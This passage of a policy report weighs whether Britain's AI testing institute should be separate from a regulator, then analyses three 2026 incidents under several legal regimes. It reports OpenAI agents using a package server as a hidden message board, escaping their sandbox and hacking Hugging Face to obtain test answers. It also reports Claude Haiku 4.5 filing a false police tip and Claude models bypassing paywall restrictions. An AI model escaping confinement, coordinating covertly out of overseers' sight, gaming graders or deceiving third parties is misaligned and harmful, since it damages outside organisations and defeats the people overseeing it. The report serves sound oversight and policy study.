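The word "intolerable" is hard to apply. An inspector can check whether a cable is unplugged, but judging whether a developer's monitoring is good enough takes someone who understands the model about as well as the developer does. In Britain, most of the officials who might qualify work at AISI. Ritchie and colleagues nevertheless lean towards keeping AISI separate, as a source of expertise like the National Cyber Security Centre. They think the case for separation would be stronger if the Trump administration treated foreign regulation of American models as overreach. With AISI separate, their regulator would depend heavily on AISI's advice, at least in its first years.

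### What separation protects

Companies probably share more with a body that cannot punish them. Ritchie and colleagues quote Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who was surprised that AISI moved as quickly as a start-up and began large-scale tests as soon as it got access. If the same testers could fine Anthropic for what they found, the company's lawyers would want to vet each exchange, and its engineers might share fewer of their doubts.

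But having two separate bodies does not guarantee this openness. The Tony Blair Institute wants AISI to keep the industry's trust by staying out of regulation, but also to pass on information that helps regulators hold developers to account. A company that knows this has almost as much reason to be guarded as if AISI imposed the fines itself. But if AISI kept everything confidential, the regulator might not hear of a danger that AISI's staff already knew about. As a compromise, a law could keep engineers' informal remarks out of penalty cases but require AISI to report any test result that reveals a serious danger.

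Separating the two roles also stops a tester from judging its own advice. If AISI had been the regulator in 2025, it would have had to rule on fixes to GPT-5's safeguards that it had helped bring about. If those fixes had later failed, it could hardly have punished OpenAI without admitting its own mistake.

Researchers and enforcers also need different habits. AISI disclosed a configuration error in its test of GPT-6.2 Astra, as good researchers should. In a penalty case, the developer's lawyers would use such an admission to attack the result, so testers might prefer safe, standard tests to new ones. Enforcement also needs lawyers and fixed deadlines, and an urgent case could pull researchers off a study for months. Cavanaugh and Camilleri already warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset.

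### What a single body would gain

Those staff are also the best reason for a single body. The European AI Office had 36 people in its evaluation unit when enforcement began. If a new British regulator hired that many from AISI, it would take roughly a third of the institute's technical staff. Both bodies would then need their own specialists in biology, cyberattacks and model behaviour, and would be competing with the companies' salaries to hire them.

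A single body can also act on what it finds. In July 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a dedicated regulator with the power to compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it identified harm. It argued that AISI was disconnected from regulatory action, which left a gap between identifying risks and preventing them (MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026)).

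The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) described how a finding can lose its value if the developer changes the model after the test. Even small changes can override a model's safety features, so the public may get a different version from the one AISI examined. A body that both tested and regulated models could require the two versions to match and check them itself. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared this with medicines, where drug companies help regulators decide what a clinical trial should measure, but the regulator decides whether the drug goes on sale. One organisation can evidently work with companies on technical questions and still have authority over them.

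Handing a case from one body to another takes time. If AISI finished its tests a week before launch and the regulator needed two weeks to study the results, the public would have the model for a week before the regulator could object. Parliament could solve most of this problem by letting the regulator put a launch on temporary hold when AISI recommends it. Preventing confusion over who is responsible would be harder. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many British regulators deal with some harms from AI but that "no single body co-ordinates" them, and a new regulator would add one more.

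### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 the US Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage a private nuclear industry and to keep it safe. Critics came to believe that promoting the industry was weakening the commission's work on safety. At hearings that began in 1972, scientists from the commission's own laboratories questioned whether emergency cooling systems would work as its regulators assumed. The division that developed reactors also controlled much of the safety research, and it had given a new type of reactor priority over tests that the regulators wanted.

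The Energy Reorganization Act of October 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. The following January, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and a separate agency took over research and development. The oil crisis was another motive, since the government wanted one agency to develop all kinds of energy.

This is a precedent for separating regulation from promotion, but not from testing. Congress gave the new regulator its own research office so that it could check the industry's safety claims, which supports giving a regulator its own testers. The precedent also suggests that a British AI regulator should not answer to a minister whose main task is to speed up the use of AI. Old attitudes may persist even after such a separation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the earlier promotional outlook had survived in the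 new regulator.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. AISI does not sell or promote AI, so it lacks the conflict of interest that Congress wanted to remove. The American government had developed much of the reactor technology and owned the main laboratories, so the regulator could buy tests from experts outside the industry. In AI, by contrast, companies own the frontier models and employ most of the people who understand them. A reactor also takes years to build and cannot leave the country, whereas an AI developer can produce several models a year without training any of them in Britain.

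### Air-accident investigators

Aviation offers a closer parallel to a tester without regulatory powers. The US National Transportation Safety Board began work in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contained the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A 1974 act made the board independent in April 1975, because an investigator may have to conclude that the regulator contributed to a crash. Congress wanted the board to be "totally separate and independent" from any other agency. In Britain, the accident investigators stayed in a government department when the Civil Aviation Authority took over regulation in 1972.

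The DC-10 airliner shows both the value and the drawback of this division. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off one over Ontario, and the pilots managed to land. The board recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor. The FAA could have made changes compulsory but let the manufacturer handle them through voluntary notices to airlines. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on another DC-10 near Paris, killing all 346 people on board. The board had found the danger but had no power to order a remedy. American law now requires the transportation secretary to reply to the board's recommendations within 90 days. A British law could similarly require an AI regulator to reply to AISI's recommendations, with a much shorter deadline.

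Accident investigators also have strong powers to obtain evidence. The American board can issue subpoenas, and British inspectors can enter premises and take wreckage away, but they cannot punish anyone. Parliament could likewise give AISI a right to examine models but no power to issue fines. This would meet the committee's demand for access without turning AISI into a regulator.

Some evidence from aviation suggests that people speak more freely to a body that cannot punish them. In 1975 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, started a programme for pilots to report their own mistakes, but many distrusted it. NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, took over collecting the reports in 1976 and removes the names from them. The system has since received well over a million reports.

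AI developers could not stay anonymous in the same way, because there are only about five leading companies and a regulator could often guess whose model a nameless report described. Investigators usually work out the cause of a crash after it has happened, while AISI has to estimate what a model might do in future. A company can dispute such an estimate more easily than the fact that a crash occurred. AISI also does much of its work just before a release, when a recommendation that takes 90 days to answer would be useless.

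### Independence from ministers and companies

Parliament would have to protect the testers from political pressure whichever design it chose. When AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote their warning in November, the Prime Minister decided whether the public would see it. He promised MPs that he would publish it, according to Byrne's transcript, but another prime minister might have kept it private.

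The Tony Blair Institute cites the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as a warning. The government set it up in 2018 and planned to make it independent but never did, which made the centre less effective. An act could give AISI's directors fixed terms, require a parliamentary hearing before their appointment, and let ministers dismiss them only for stated reasons. These protections have limits. American nuclear commissioners serve five-year terms, yet President Trump dismissed one in June 2025.

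Funding can also compromise independence. A tax-funded body has to please the Treasury, while one funded by fees may want to please the companies that pay them. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimated in 2024 that effective safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and suggested a levy on the industry, as in finance and pharmaceuticals. Split equally among five developers, £100 million would be £20 million each, which the largest could easily afford. But if one of them left the British market, the body would lose a fifth of its budget. A levy set by law, with the Treasury covering any shortfall, would be safer than a fee for each test, which would give the tester a financial reason to please its customers.

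Funding rules cannot resolve the conflicts of interest that arise when staff move between the government and developers. Chi Onwurah raised one case in a September letter on the House of Commons website. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to keep chairing ARIA, the public research funder. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked whether some conflicts were too serious to manage by having the person sit out certain decisions.

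A long ban on working for developers would reduce such conflicts, but it would also put off the people AISI most needs. Technical knowledge of frontier models goes out of date within months, so two years away from them could badly damage a researcher's career. Narrower rules would put off fewer people. New staff could be required to sell any shares in developers and avoid working on their former employer's models for a year, and departing staff could be required to wait a few months before dealing with their former AISI colleagues on a new employer's behalf. A regulator would need stricter rules than a research body, because its staff could do a future employer a much larger favour.

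Publishing evaluations would let outsiders judge whether these protections work. The law could require AISI to publish each one within a fixed time after the model's release, leaving out details that would help attackers. Developers could correct errors and add a reply, but they should not have a veto, which the South Korean institute has in effect given them.

### Testing the claim about cooperation

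Much of the case for two bodies depends on the prediction that companies will cooperate less with a tester that can punish them. AISI could help check that prediction by recording how many days before release it receives each model, whether the developer switches off safeguards for the tests, whether testers can read the model's reasoning, and how many problems the company reports without being asked.

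A fall in these figures after a British law took effect would not be enough to blame the law, because release schedules might have become shorter everywhere. It would help to compare the same developers' behaviour in a country whose law had not changed. Suppose that AISI's average access falls from 20 days before release to 12, while the American testing centre's falls from 20 to 15. The British law would then explain about

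(20 − 12) − (20 − 15) = 3 days

of the loss. With so few developers, one company's decision could distort the averages, so the comparison should also look at each company separately.

The European AI Office, which gained its powers in August 2026, already offers a partial test of the prediction. If OpenAI and Anthropic have since shown the office fewer models, or shown them later, while treating AISI as before, that would support it. The office's shortage of testers could also explain such a change. A company's warning that it would share less is weaker evidence, because the company has an interest in avoiding regulation.

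The comparison should also include developers that share nothing voluntarily. A law might make four cooperative companies more guarded and still leave the government knowing more, if it gave the government access to the models of several others. To measure either effect, AISI would have to start keeping these records before Parliament passes a law.

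## Three incidents of 2026 before release, and what each legal regime could have done

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their models had acted outside their instructions on real computer systems during training or testing. Three of these incidents show how far the law in Britain, the United States, California and the European Union covers training and testing. Most of the evidence comes from the companies.

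### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The July break-in at Hugging Face originated in training runs that began in May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company meant many of the agents in these runs to work alone and without internet access. They could use an internal server that supplied software packages, and on 12 May an agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Agents gradually came to use the server as a message board. On 26 May an agent reached the internet through it, and others learned the method from the board.

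A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who handled the next problem did not know about the message board. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic crashed the server. OpenAI had rebuilt it by 8 July, which happened to erase the board, and restarted its cybersecurity tests. The agents were back on the internet the same day.

One of the tests, ExploitGym, contained 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents searched other companies' systems for the answers, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found the board and 700 joined the attack. Most already had the answer they needed but carried on because they had wrongly concluded that the grader would also check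 how they had found it.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began, when the agents were attacking the company's internal network. OpenAI linked the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day, notified Hugging Face and told the public on 21 July. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that, according to a spokesperson, the company had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

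OpenAI took the research model mainly responsible out of use, encrypted it and delayed some training. It now monitors all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Staff who receive the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI had a similar system in July but did not run it on these tests. The company believes the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report.

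### The September pause

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access. The precautions it had announced in August were apparently not enough. It resumed on 1 October and described the pause in its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*.

Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI uses its strongest models to keep testing whether the confinement holds. It also reviews each model before staff start using it for work, and again before release. This time OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models for 11 days, a much stronger reaction than in early July, when it restarted its tests within days of the server crash.

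### Anthropic's tests on real websites

On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to make up tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit filling in forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

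Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police had not known about it either and called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic published its findings on 9 October. It also reported that Claude models had exploited flaws on outside servers and got around restrictions to reach data available only for a fee. Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal.

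Anthropic then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It had already tightened its controls after disclosing in July that Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic filter that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. That filter might not have stopped the false tip, because Anthropic had deliberately given the model internet access.

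Haiku 4.5 was already on sale, so this incident happened during a company's internal use of a released model.

### What the law allowed

The table applies the law in force at the time to the three incidents. A question mark in brackets indicates an uncertain reading.

| | Britain | US federal government | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the law cover unreleased models or internal use? | No | No specific law; export controls might apply (?) | Yes, for models above 10²⁶ operations | Internal use of released models, perhaps (?); pure research models, probably not (?) |
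| Did the company have to tell officials? | No | No | Probably not (?) | About Hugging Face, perhaps (?); about the others, probably not (?) |
| By when, if the duty applied? | No deadline | No deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life was in imminent danger | Without undue delay; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach under the code |
| Could officials enter or test? | Only with consent | Only with consent | No, but the attorney general could subpoena evidence | The Commission could demand access to a covered model from 2 August |
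| Could officials order a stop? | No | Perhaps, through an export control letter (?) | Only by asking a court (?) | They could restrict a model on the market, but probably not a training run (?) |
| What was the maximum penalty? | None specific to AI | None specific to AI | $1 million per violation of SB 53 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; perhaps no fine for July (?) |

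General criminal law would not have helped much either. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI told the models to attack another company. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that a foreign state would probably have violated the act if it had deliberately done the same to Hugging Face. The White House's voluntary framework was not finished until 31 July, and it deals with models that a developer is about to share with outside partners. An export control letter like the one Anthropic received in June might have kept foreign employees away from OpenAI's research model, but it would have had the same doubtful legal basis, and American staff could have kept working with the model.

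California's law covers unreleased models, and OpenAI's research model was probably above the law's threshold because it was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to Mission Local, an official confirmed at a hearing on 10 August that the state did not consider the break-in a critical safety incident.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, are less certain and think the law's category for models that deceive their developer might apply. The exception for tests designed to provoke such behaviour arguably does not apply, because OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills and had not designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation, but that reading seems too broad, since almost any misbehaviour in a test could then escape the reporting rule. The category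 also requires a material increase in catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest element to show because the damage was limited. OpenAI's own description of the incident in August as a "warning shot" would help a prosecutor show this, though it does not prove that the models deceived anyone.

Even if the duty had applied and the 15 days had run from 20 July, the deadline would have been 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI told the public. Arnold and Llerena also point out that the state laws require little more than the date and a short summary. OpenAI's voluntary report was far more informative.

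What the EU could have done depends partly on the model involved. The unreleased research model drove the main attack, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also reproduced one of the break-ins and copied private test data into a public dataset. If Sol was on the European market by then, OpenAI had to assess and reduce its risks, although the company could argue that the AI Act's research exemption covered the test. The European Commission told MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that the Commission would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty.

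The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This limit fits Anthropic's case better than OpenAI's, because Anthropic sent Claude to real websites on purpose while OpenAI had tried to keep its agents offline. But Haiku 4.5 belongs to Anthropic's line of smaller models and may not count as posing systemic risk. The false tip also falls well short of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes.

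The break-in at Hugging Face is a stronger candidate for a report. Under the code's five-day deadline, counted from 20 July, the report would have been due on 25 July. OpenAI has previously differed with outsiders over what it should report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the company filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported.

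According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or January. People familiar with the matter suggested that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission adopts this argument and the courts accept it, the Act will cover much more of the development stage than its wording suggests. It is uncertain whether the Commission could fine a company for a breach that ended before its powers began on 2 August.

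### With the British amendment or the SAFE AI Act in force

The British government's amendment to its cybersecurity bill would let officials inspect AI companies and test their models, and ministers are considering a system for reporting near misses. If the regulations treated an unplanned internet connection as a near miss, OpenAI might have had to report one in late May or early June, about six weeks before the break-in. Officials could then have asked whether the agents were still online and who at OpenAI knew about it. They could not have stopped a training run in the United States, and the regulations might not have let them inspect the research model.

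Under the SAFE AI Act, the US government would test models before internal deployment. Those tests might have come too late for OpenAI's research model, which caused trouble while the company was still training and testing it. Evaluators working inside OpenAI would have had a better chance of catching the problem in time. If they could read the training logs, they might have seen the message board in May and objected when OpenAI restarted its tests on 8 July. The commerce secretary could then have issued an emergency order.

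Under the draft's liability rule, Hugging Face could have claimed compensation from OpenAI, though the Philadelphia police would have had little to claim. But most of the act's measures start 18 months after it passes, so Congress would have had to pass it by November 2024 for them to be in force by 26 May 2026.

### Rules that apply on release

A rule that applied only on release would not have covered the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI never planned to release it. A test required before staff could use the model for their own work might also have come too late. Lagodinsky told MLex that the risk "materializes with technological availability", not when the public gets a model. Arnold and Llerena similarly want transparency laws to focus less on deployment and give governments more information about models that are not public.

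Testing the public version of a model may also reveal little about how it behaves inside the company. After the break-in, OpenAI found that its models, when run with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. An official who tested only that version might reasonably have thought it safe.

Haiku 4.5 had already been released when it sent the false tip, so another check before release would not have helped. The problem was Anthropic's instructions and monitoring. A useful rule would have covered how companies test models on the open internet, whether or not the models have been released. It would also need to cover outside testers. In August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system because an independent testing company had misconfigured the test, according to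 the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

These incidents are weaker evidence that companies hide their failures. OpenAI published a detailed account that no state law required and let outsiders investigate, and Anthropic found the false tip by searching its own logs. But Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did, and no one can tell how many incidents other developers have not disclosed. Arnold and Llerena also point out that a company that discloses a failure attracts more scrutiny than one that stays silent.

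The reported harm was small. The agents took limited private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI found no effect on its own customers. This is a good reason not to treat the incidents as catastrophes, but it is weaker evidence of how much harm was possible. The agents, which were looking for test answers, had gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers. Someone who deliberately used the same abilities to destroy data could have done much more damage.

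It is also uncertain whether a legal duty would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's staff had the important warning in May, but it did not reach the people who decided to restart the tests. A reporting deadline might have forced the company to pass the warning on, if the team had recognised it as reportable. A badly designed duty could discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic would have had nothing to report about Philadelphia if it had never searched its logs. Arnold and Llerena therefore want minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company cannot avoid reporting by assessing less. They would also let companies send a short notice first and the details later, and combine less urgent incidents in periodic reports.
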